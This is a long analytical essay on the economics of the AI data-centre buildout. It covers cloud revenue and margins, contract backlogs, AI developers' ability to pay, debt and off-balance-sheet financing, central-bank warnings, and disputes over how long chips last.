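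Profit margins, like sales, suggest that capacity isn't running ahead of demand, since a glut would normally push prices and margins down. In the third quarter, AWS's operating margin was 38.7%. Google Cloud's was 36.2%, up from 23.7% a year earlier. These margins account for depreciation on equipment in use, but unfinished data centres don't depreciate yet, so part of the cost of the 2026 buildout is still missing from reported profits.

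Results like these persuaded several analysts in April that the spending was justified. "The bear thesis is garbage," said Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Tom's Hardware. Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com thought Alphabet could easily afford its plans because its revenue growth looked durable. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company's AI margins were better than its cloud margins had been at a similar stage. But Lee Sustar of the research firm Forrester pointed out that Alphabet had spent $35.7 billion in the quarter while its cloud division took in $20 billion.

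By October, Monteiro was more worried. Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion, below the $43.2 billion analysts expected. He said in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) that AI spending had previously hurt only the company's cash flow, but "this quarter it started showing up in profits too". Operating profit was still 30% higher than a year earlier, so for now the cost is only slowing profit growth.

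### Does revenue cover the yearly cost?

Estimates of AI data centres' revenue relative to their cost have risen quickly. In 2025, the investor Harris Kupperman calculated that the data centres built that year would depreciate by $40 billion a year and bring in $15–20 billion, according to Futurism's *Cloud Burn*. The research firm Exponential View later estimated AI revenue outside China at $25 billion for the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation (*New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off*). In November, Warren and Gildea, writing for the same firm, estimated that AI infrastructure revenue covered 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

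These estimates cover different things, so the rise from under 50% to 143% overstates the improvement. Kupperman looked only at new data centres, which take time to fill. There is still a clear improvement, and by the November estimate AI passes the test that telecoms failed.

The estimate includes only data centres that are already running. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64% a year, to 2.7 times its current level, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If "cover" means that revenue equals cost, the yearly cost will then be almost four times what it is now.

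| Revenue growth in each of the two years | Share of the yearly cost covered at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 73% |
| 55% | 89% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 100% | 149% |

Amazon expects AWS to grow just over 40% a year, and the whole cloud market grew 55% over the past year. Both rates are below 64%, but they include a lot of ordinary computing, which grows more slowly than AI. Microsoft's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $37 billion in the first quarter, up 123% from a year earlier. AI revenue growth could therefore slow a good deal and still be 64%. Companies can also cancel undelivered chip orders, which would lower the target.

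### Contracts worth $2 trillion

Cloud companies point to their backlogs, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. By May 2026, the big cloud companies' backlogs had reached about $2 trillion. At the end of September, three of the companies held $1.8 trillion, according to Sean's figures.

| | Backlog, 30 September 2026 | When the revenue is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | After 2.3 years on average |
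| AWS | About $578 billion | Average of 6.1 years left |
| Google Cloud | $560.8 billion | Just over 55% within two years |

Google's backlog was $155 billion a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. The contracts due within two years are worth about $154 billion a year, a quarter more than Google Cloud's current sales. Customers also exceeded their initial commitments by 45% in the first quarter and by more than 50% in the second.

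Longer contracts give server owners more protection. AWS's average of 6.1 years is about as long as a server's assumed life. Microsoft's is only 2.3 years, although its backlog also includes ordinary software subscriptions. If demand weakens, Microsoft will have to find new customers for many servers that still have years of use left.

Much of this backlog comes from a few customers, so it depends on their ability to pay. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. That equals about half of the three companies' combined backlog, though Anthropic may owe some of the money to other suppliers. The commitment excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing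 payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay?

The two developers are in very different positions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year | About $50 billion a year at the end of November |
| Recent growth | 47% over the previous quarter | Almost none in two months |
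| Latest quarterly operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its spending in the third quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue had grown by 144% in the previous quarter, when the company made an operating profit. Anthropic blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its willingness to pay extra for computing power at short notice is further evidence that the shortage is real.

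Anthropic's commitments are based on the assumption that its fast growth will continue. It has to pay $70 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion. The remaining $825 billion, spread over the following ten years, would come to about $83 billion a year, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can afford this if its revenue doubles again, but not if it stays at the current rate.

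OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its costs. Even at the November rate, it would take in about $12.5 billion a quarter, which is less than its latest quarterly loss. So on average, more than half of the money OpenAI pays a cloud company comes from investors. The cloud company records the same revenue whether the money came from customers or investors, so estimates that count its revenue as paying demand include the investors' money.

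Until the autumn, OpenAI could argue that growth would close the gap. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but then stalled at 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of its GPT-6.2 model and said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's annual revenue figure is also partly a forecast, because it combines subscription payments with a projection based on recent usage.

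Some of OpenAI's customers may have gone to rivals, so its two flat months don't show that demand for AI has stalled. Those rivals need servers too, so the owner of a data centre built for OpenAI could find another tenant while computing power is scarce. Finding one would be harder if OpenAI and its rivals slowed down at the same time.

### What one year's spending has to earn

Tunguz published a simple break-even calculation for $431 billion of AI capex. Paying off that sum over five years takes $86 billion a year, and 5% interest adds $22 billion. If running costs use up 40% of revenue, the data centres have to bring in $180 billion a year. That was five times the $35 billion of AI revenue Tunguz counted, but his revenue figure is now out of date, because Microsoft's AI revenue alone passed it in the first quarter.

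A fuller calculation must allow for buildings that outlast servers and investors who want a return above 5%. Suppose companies spend $800 billion in one year, roughly what the five plan for 2026. As at Alphabet, 65% goes to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres, which last 20 years on average. Investors require a return of 10% a year, and running costs are $100 billion a year, assuming every machine is in use from the first day and rents stay the same.

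For equipment that costs *C* and lasts *n* years, the yearly income that repays the cost with a return of *r* is

*C* × *r* ÷ [1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ]

| $ billion a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networking ($520 billion) | 119 | 209 |
| Data centres ($280 billion) | 33 | 33 |
| Running costs | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue needed | 252 | 342 |

Halving the servers' life raises the revenue the companies need by $90 billion a year, or 36%. The required return matters less, since with six-year servers the companies would still need $201 billion a year if investors only wanted their money back.

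This has to be new revenue, because existing sales are already paying for older equipment. Combined revenue at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose by 56% in the year to the third quarter, from an annual rate of $282 billion to $440 billion. If servers last six years, adding the required $252 billion would take growth of 57%, so another year like the last would roughly pay for the 2026 spending. If servers last three years, the required growth would be 78%. The companies plan to spend even more in 2027, which will require further new revenue.

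The cloud businesses don't have to earn the whole amount, because some of the capex pays for Amazon's warehouses and some replaces worn-out equipment. Meta has to earn its return mainly from advertising, which makes the effect of its AI spending hard to isolate. Meta's revenue grew by 33% in the first quarter, but Mike Proulx of Forrester saw "no material AI revenue yet". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had no "very precise plan for exactly how each product is going to scale".

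By this calculation, depreciation on the $800 billion would be about $101 billion a year with six-year servers, so revenue has to be 2.5 times depreciation to give investors their 10%. In Exponential View's first-quarter figures, AI revenue was only 1.2 times depreciation. That was enough to replace the equipment eventually, if running costs were very low, but not to give investors that return. The November figure of 143% is reassuring if "yearly cost" includes running costs and a return, but much less so if it means only depreciation.

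### When AI output gets cheaper

The calculation assumed steady rents, but AI output is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Server rents don't have to fall nearly as fast as the price per answer, because better software lets old servers do more work too. Suppose software lets every server answer 6.5 times as many questions as a year ago, and a new server answers twice as many as an old one of the same price. An answer from a new server then costs a thirteenth of what an answer cost a year ago. If prices fall by the same proportion, an old server sells 6.5 times as many answers at a thirteenth of the price, so its income halves. Its income falls further if customers don't buy enough answers to keep it busy. Better equipment for sending data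 down fibre had a similar effect on older networks in the 1990s.

Falling rents also raise the revenue needed to break even. If rents drop by 20% a year, the $800 billion investment has to bring in $387 billion in its first year with six-year servers, instead of $252 billion. With three-year servers, the figure rises from $342 billion to $415 billion. The increase is larger for six-year servers because they earn more of their income late, after rents have fallen. By the sixth year, their revenue would be down to $127 billion, still above running costs, so the owners would keep renting them out in competition with newer servers.

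AI usage has grown quickly, but the price of a given result has fallen faster. AI companies measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Business customers and developers who connect directly to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. That rose to 10 billion in the next quarter, then to 16 billion and 22 billion in the first two quarters of 2026. At that pace, usage grows 4.6-fold a year. If customers had kept buying the same quality of output at prices that fell 13-fold, their spending would have dropped by almost two-thirds.

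Customers are spending more even as older models get cheaper, most likely because they are moving to better models and harder tasks. Alphabet's revenue from products built on its generative AI models was nearly nine times as high in the first quarter as a year earlier. Customers who were already using Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. The number of Google customers who had each used at least 10 trillion tokens over the previous year rose from 35 in April to about 75 in October.

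Token counts alone are poor evidence of paying demand, because some tokens earn far more than others. Creative Strategies warns in *The Inference Payback* that volume can look healthy while prices fall and the cost of serving customers rises. It sees companies starting to set real budgets for AI, but doubts that those budgets can pay for the whole buildout without consumer revenue and gains in Big Tech's own products.

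Those internal uses are less exposed to falling prices. Alphabet said in April that it had cut the cost of its core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving to its Gemini 3 model. Alphabet can keep such savings, while a company that mainly rents out servers has to pass more of them on to customers once they can choose between suppliers.

Capacity has been scarce throughout 2026, so customers have had little choice. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that 2028 to 2030 will be a better test of demand, because much more of the capacity now under construction should be in use by then.

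## Who is funding the AI buildout, and who would bear the losses?

Until 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft paid for data centres with cash from advertising, retail and software. Some people therefore thought the AI boom was safer than the telecoms boom, because a failed data centre would reduce these companies' profits but bankrupt nobody. The Economist argued in a May column that this was no longer true. Since the start of 2025, five big technology companies had raised $260 billion by selling bonds. They had also promised $820 billion in future lease payments and $680 billion in other commitments.

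The Federal Reserve came to a similar view in its November *Financial Stability Report*. It found that strong cash flow had limited the cloud companies' need to borrow, but only until this year, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026).

### From cash to debt

Capital spending now exceeds operating cash flow at several of the companies, and they have to raise the difference elsewhere. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) puts Amazon's third-quarter shortfall at about $35 billion. Its figure for Oracle's operating cash flow, $23.1 billion, is higher than Oracle's revenue, which would mean that customers paid a lot in advance. By that figure, Oracle's shortfall was $5.4 billion, less than its revenue alone suggested. In the week after 29 October, four companies raised $50 billion and another €15 billion. Alphabet has also sold new shares, according to The Philadelphia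 Inquirer's *America’s biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It’s risky for everyone*, and analysts expect all five companies to have negative free cash flow in 2027.

Totals for the new debt depend on which borrowers they include. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Cloud companies and data-centre developers together had sold nearly $368 billion by late October, according to Bloomberg data (董, *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*). The Fed's count of all debt tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Even the Fed's count leaves out some privately negotiated deals (EconoTimes, *AI-Related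 Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

The largest companies can still easily afford this debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the recorded debt of seven big technology companies to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. At 5.5% interest, $800 billion would cost $44 billion a year, and Alphabet alone made $40.6 billion of operating profit in the third quarter. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. This comparison makes their finances look a little stronger than they are, because earnings before depreciation leave out the cost of replacing servers.

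### The commitments outside the accounts

The companies' other promises are much larger than their debt. Three counts from 2026 cover slightly different companies.

| | The Economist, May | Federal Reserve, November | Bank of England, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | The five | The five, Broadcom and Nvidia | The five and SpaceX |
| Leases | $820 billion | Over $1 trillion, not yet started | — |
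| Other commitments | $680 billion | Over $2 trillion | — |
| Total including recorded debt | — | About $3.8 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |

The Fed's "other commitments" are mainly take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay for an agreed amount even if it no longer wants it. The total doubled between the first two columns partly because the Fed added two chip companies, so the increase doesn't show that commitments doubled in a few months. The total may also count some equipment twice. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of parts to make them, the seven companies have $13 billion of commitments for $10 billion of chips.

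These sums are also not forecasts of losses. According to the Bank of England, as reported in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the companies will get buildings, chips and electricity for their money. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reconstructed the Fed's number from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders, while only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. The main danger for the big companies is therefore having to pay for capacity they no longer need.

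### How a special-purpose vehicle pays for a data centre

A technology company can use a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project, to get a data centre without borrowing the money itself. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026), a short article by three BIS economists, describes the usual arrangement. Here is how it might work for a hypothetical $10 billion data centre.

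1. A technology company and an investment firm set up the vehicle. The investment firm puts in $1.2 billion for 80% of the shares, and the technology company puts in $300 million for 20%.
2. The vehicle borrows the other $8.5 billion from insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. It will repay them over 20 years at 6.5% interest.
3. The technology company signs a lease at $900 million a year, starting when the data centre is ready. Lenders accept the deal largely because of this lease, since the vehicle has no other income.
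4. Each year, $771 million of the rent goes to the lenders and the remaining $129 million to the vehicle's owners.
5. The lease lasts only five years, but the technology company can renew it. To reassure the lenders, it guarantees part of the building's value in case it leaves.

Suppose demand for AI collapses and the technology company leaves after five years. The vehicle still owes $7.25 billion, but the data centre sells for $4 billion. Who covers the $3.25 billion shortfall depends on the guarantee.

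| Loss, $ billion (ignoring rent already received) | No guarantee | Guarantee capped at $2 billion | Guarantee covers all the debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology company | 0.30 | 2.30 | 3.55 |
| Investment firm | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Lenders | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Meta used a structure like this in 2025 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta's initial leases run for four years, with options to extend. Meta also agreed to make a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value.

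BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the technology company takes on obligations much like debt, while most of the debt itself stays out of its accounts. In the example, the company can use a $10 billion data centre but has promised only $4.5 billion of rent. If it had signed for all 20 years, it would have promised $18 billion, worth about $9.9 billion today at 6.5% interest. The Fed adds up such payments without discounting them, which is one reason it warns against comparing its total directly with debt.

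A short lease makes the technology company's commitments look smaller and leaves the lenders with more of the risk, as do exit clauses, which BIS says are common in these contracts. These deals can also keep spending out of capex, so the five companies' 40% ratio of capex to revenue understates how much capacity they are adding.

### Following the money round

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that shows how circular financing works. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, running on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic can therefore use the investors' money to pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft can use that revenue to buy chips from Nvidia.

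If both companies invest the maximum, their $15 billion will equal half of the $30 billion Anthropic has promised Microsoft. The other half has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. A circular deal is much less worrying once the company in the middle has enough customers of its own, and raising the other half looks easier now than it did at the start of 2026. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, judging by its later growth, so $30 billion was more than six quarters of sales. At the third-quarter rate, it is less than two quarters of sales.

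The announcement omitted when Anthropic would pay, what it had to do to receive the full investment, and how much Microsoft would spend on Nvidia's chips to serve Anthropic, so outsiders could not calculate how much of Microsoft's revenue from Anthropic began as Microsoft's or Nvidia's own money. BIS finds that companies usually disclose little about such deals. It also warns that some may pledge the same asset to several lenders, so two lenders might each believe they could seize the same servers if the borrower stopped paying.

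Microsoft and Nvidia are buying shares in Anthropic, a customer, rather than lending to it as Lucent did to its customers. Anthropic doesn't have to repay them, so their investment can't push it into default, but they could lose the whole investment if Anthropic fails.

Chipmakers also offer something closer to Lucent's loan guarantees. According to 第一财经, the Fed found that chipmakers often guarantee the future value of GPUs that customers use as security for loans, and that share purchases usually accompany these deals. Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion at a data-centre campus in Ohio owned by the developer SB Energy. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, then shrinks over 20 years.

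Guarantees for other companies are only 4% of the Fed's $3 trillion, but that is about $120 billion. Nvidia's maximum guarantee in Ohio alone is nearly that much. Tenants are most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips and its stakes in AI developers would be losing value.

### How the official warnings changed

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS judged that risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". AI investment was small compared with some earlier booms, and the leading AI companies had historically carried little debt. Private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. The economists were puzzled that private lenders charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points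 they charged other borrowers. Lenders were treating AI as an ordinary risk while stock prices implied extraordinary profits, so either the lenders or the stock investors were probably wrong.

By June, the BIS was warning about a wider chain of borrowers. Its annual report said that falling returns could cause a sudden loss of funding and a long investment bust. Engineering and construction contractors were especially exposed because their finances were weak. The BIS named the 2008 financial crisis and the brief market panic of March 2020 as precedents, and said that a sharp fall in prices had the potential to be similarly disruptive. The headline on The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) was less careful, saying that the damage could match the 2008 crisis.

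The June report also said that AI and information technology made up about 15% of the portfolios of direct lending funds, the main kind of private credit fund. The June figure is not comparable with January's 5% because it includes IT companies that have little to do with AI. The report found that this lending had quadrupled in five years.

In July, the Bank of England listed AI companies' complex and opaque debt as a threat, according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank said growing links between lenders and borrowers made stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. But it also found that there had been little spillover from recent market swings into other markets, and that the British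 financial system had been resilient.

Between January and November, the companies borrowed far more and investors grew more cautious. Officials began to measure commitments that Aldasoro and colleagues had only warned about, and the Fed published its first section on data-centre debt. By October, data-centre developers were paying up to 7.2% on bonds that rating agencies considered fairly safe, and investors had sold off the bonds of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power. 董 reports that the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default had risen sharply.

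The tone may have changed partly because the January paper gave the views of three economists, while the later reports gave the views of institutions whose job is to look for threats. But market participants became more worried too. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 of them, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

### Who would lose

Shareholders of the big technology companies would lose first and probably most. Lenders are paid before them, and a company's market value can fall by much more than its data centres cost. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, nearly five times what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, though prices later partly recovered. Losses would spread far beyond Silicon Valley, because many pension funds follow a leading world stock index that is about 64% American shares.

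People who own bonds issued by Alphabet or Microsoft are much safer. They would lose money if they sold after investors grew nervous. For example, if the market interest rate on a ten-year bond paying 5% rises to 6%, its price falls by about 7%. But an owner who keeps the bond until it matures still gets every payment unless the company defaults. Oracle's bondholders have less protection, because the company's planned capital spending is about equal to its entire revenue.

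Private lenders and insurers are more exposed, because many have lent to data-centre projects rather than to the technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of this debt. BIS economists warned in March that the deals were tying insurers more closely to the hyperscalers (Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026)). If an insurer lost money on a data centre, its shareholders would normally bear the loss before its policyholders did.

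Officials disagree on how quickly private lenders' losses could spread. Zhang Tao, a BIS official quoted in Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026), thinks a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much money comes from hedge funds and private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that most private credit funds lock up investors' money for four to eight years, so investors can't all withdraw it at once. Funds sold to ordinary savers are more vulnerable, and some have already sold assets to pay investors who wanted to leave.

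Banks finance many of these lenders. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the buildout (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)). Much of that is probably safe, since it includes loans to some of the world's most profitable companies. But Barr warned that complex financing makes it hard to see who would bear the losses (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). Investors who can't tell which lenders are in trouble may pull back from all of them.

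AI developers could lose the most relative to their size. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy far more computing than their present revenue could pay for. If either failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and cloud companies would lose a large customer and, in some cases, a valuable stake in the developer. Chipmakers would lose orders as soon as AI developers and cloud companies cut spending, before any guarantee came due.

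### Compared with carriers and drillers

Most of the new telecoms carriers and shale drillers had no other profitable business, so when their investments earned less than expected, they could not pay their lenders. By contrast, if everything Alphabet bought in 2026 turned out worthless, the loss would equal about five quarters of its operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Its shareholders would lose money, but the company could still pay its debts with income from search advertising.

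CoreWeave and the special-purpose vehicles are much more like the 1990s telecom carriers than Big Tech is, because they rely on borrowed money and have one line of business. Big Tech's profits protect their lenders only as far as its contracts require. If a technology company has signed a 20-year lease without an exit clause, the vehicle's lenders can count on that company's profits for 20 years. If the company can leave after five years, the lenders are relying on the vehicle to find another tenant, even though the departure would suggest that demand is weak.

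## What would be left if the spending stopped?

The railways and the fibre-optic networks ruined many of their investors, but the public used them for decades afterwards. AI's buildings and grid connections are also likely to stay useful for decades. But most of the money goes on chips and servers, which would be out of date if they sat unused for ten years, as the fibre did.

### Who ended up with the fibre

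In 2001, carriers were using only about 5% of their installed fibre capacity, and the rest took about a decade to fill, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*. Few of the original investors still owned the networks by then. In 2003, state-owned Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, a price that valued all its shares at about $400 million. Global Crossing had reported $22.4 billion in assets when it filed for bankruptcy. VSNL, part of India's Tata group, paid $130 million for an undersea network that Tyco had spent more than $2 billion building.

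The public gained because the networks were resold at low prices. If a network cost $1 billion, its owners need $100 million a year after running costs to earn a 10% return. A buyer who pays $130 million for it needs only $13 million a year, and so can charge customers far less and still earn 10%.

Fibre stayed useful while it sat unused. Carriers expected it to last 20 to 30 years, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend*, so a cable that sat dark for ten years still had at least half its expected life left. The new owners had to buy up-to-date equipment for each end, but they didn't have to dig the trench again.

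### What the AI money has bought

Aldasoro and colleagues' GDP estimate uses the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of a data centre's cost and the structure a quarter. The companies' own figures are similar.

| Part | Share of spending | Assumed life in company accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, servers and networking | 65% at Alphabet; at Microsoft, about two-thirds in the second quarter of 2026 and three-quarters in the third | Five to six years |
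| Buildings, with their power and cooling systems | 35% at Alphabet; at Microsoft, about a third in the second quarter and a quarter in the third | 25 years at Microsoft; 7–40 years for different parts at Alphabet |
| Power connections | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Suppose a company spends $70 billion on servers that last six years and $30 billion on buildings that last 25, and then has to wait ten years for customers. The servers' assumed life is over by then, and $18 billion of the buildings' value is left. If the company had spent the $100 billion on fibre with a 25-year life, $60 billion of the fibre's value would be left.

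### The dispute over chip lifetimes

The assumption that servers last six years is recent. theCUBE Research reports that Amazon depreciated its servers over three years in 2017 and six by 2024, while Alphabet and Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2023. Assuming a longer life raises profit immediately because it lowers annual depreciation. Meta extended its assumed server life from five years to five and a half in 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

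Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Chris Brightman, an investment manager quoted in an April article in Fortune (2026), also thinks AI hardware lasts much less time than companies assume in their accounts. He contrasts it with steel mills and rail tracks, which companies depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

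The table is for a company that buys $100 billion of servers. The last row assumes that the company buys another $100 billion every year.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation, six-year life | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Depreciation, four-year life | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in pre-tax profit from using four years | −8.3 | −8.3 | −8.3 | −8.3 | +16.7 | +16.7 |
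| Same, with $100 billion of purchases every year | −8.3 | −16.7 | −25.0 | −33.3 | −16.7 | 0 |

Depreciating a single purchase over four years instead of six cuts profit by $8.3 billion a year at first, and later years make up the difference. If purchases stay level, the choice no longer affects annual profit by the sixth year, because depreciation equals spending either way. A longer life therefore raises reported profit mainly while spending is growing. If server purchases have been growing by 70% a year and reach $520 billion, using six years instead of four raises that year's profit by about $76 billion. Burry's estimate averages $59 billion a year, which is plausible if four years is the right life.

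Chips can physically last much longer than that. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google and Microsoft kept three older Nvidia models in their clouds for about seven to nine years after launch, and withdrew them for reasons other than chip failure. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced only six of about 1,050 newer GPUs, a rate below 1% a year, though some had been running for only a few months. According to *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

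"Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable," Burry wrote, in a passage quoted by DSHR's Blog in *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026). He compared old chips to the ageing planes that airlines bring out for Thanksgiving crowds, which barely make money. Brightman counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and a return for investors. That is a good test of whether the investment has failed, but an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep.

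### What older chips earned in 2026

Rents are the best evidence of what older chips are worth, and in 2026 they contradicted the critics' predictions. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, and it is now two generations behind the company's newest chips. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the next generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and related chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) predicted that it would soon make no sense to run H100s in data centres short of power, whatever the rent.

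The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The H100's hourly cloud price, a different measure, was $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. That was about half the price of the newer B200.

The companies say older chips move to less demanding work. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs useful because the models are so cheap to run. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that better software also keeps old hardware productive for longer.

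But the rents rose during a shortage. Customers who couldn't get the newest chips rented H100s instead, so the rents reflect what old chips earn when new ones are scarce. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s sold for up to $50,000 in mid-2024, and their prices then fell sharply as supply recovered. Resale prices could fall further in a bust, because buyers need power, cooling and a network to run the chips. Princeton CITP points out that the companies that have those are mostly the ones that would be selling.

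The resale price also affects depreciation. A $60,000 server depreciates by $10,000 a year whether the company keeps it for six years or expects to sell it for $30,000 after three. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, gives this as one reason not to assume that a company is cheating when it reports longer server lives. He also notes that managers who choose too long a life will have to explain a loss later. Amazon took such a loss, a charge of about $920 million, when it retired equipment early. It also cut the life of some servers from six years to five starting in 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI.

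The absence of large write-downs elsewhere is weak evidence that the chips are holding their value. Under American rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to bring in is less than the equipment's value in the accounts (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Suppose a group of servers has $50 billion of value left in the accounts and will bring in $17.5 billion a year for three more years. The total is $52.5 billion, so the company writes off nothing, even though that income is worth only $43.5 billion today when discounted at 10% a year.

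It seems defensible to assume that a chip stays in use for six years, but harder to defend spreading its cost evenly over them. Zeoli argues that GPUs earn most of their money early, which no big cloud company's depreciation reflects. If rents fall by 20% a year, a chip earns 66% of its six-year revenue in the first three years, while the company charges only 50% of its cost. This overstates early profits even if the chip lasts exactly six years. A bust would make the problem worse, because rents would fall fastest while the companies still had to charge most of the cost of their newest chips.

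### Buildings and power connections

Buildings are the closest thing in the AI boom to the telecoms carriers' trenches, though they are less adaptable. DSHR's Blog doubts that the data centres now under construction will fit even the next major generation of Nvidia's equipment. Microsoft, by contrast, said its operating history justified extending the assumed life of its buildings to 25 years. Even if DSHR's Blog is right, an outdated AI building could probably hold ordinary servers, which need less power and cooling for the same floor space.

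American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that the big technology companies now want shorter first terms with options to renew, because the equipment inside lasts only four to six years. After a bust, many buildings could therefore be sold cheaply, as the fibre networks were.

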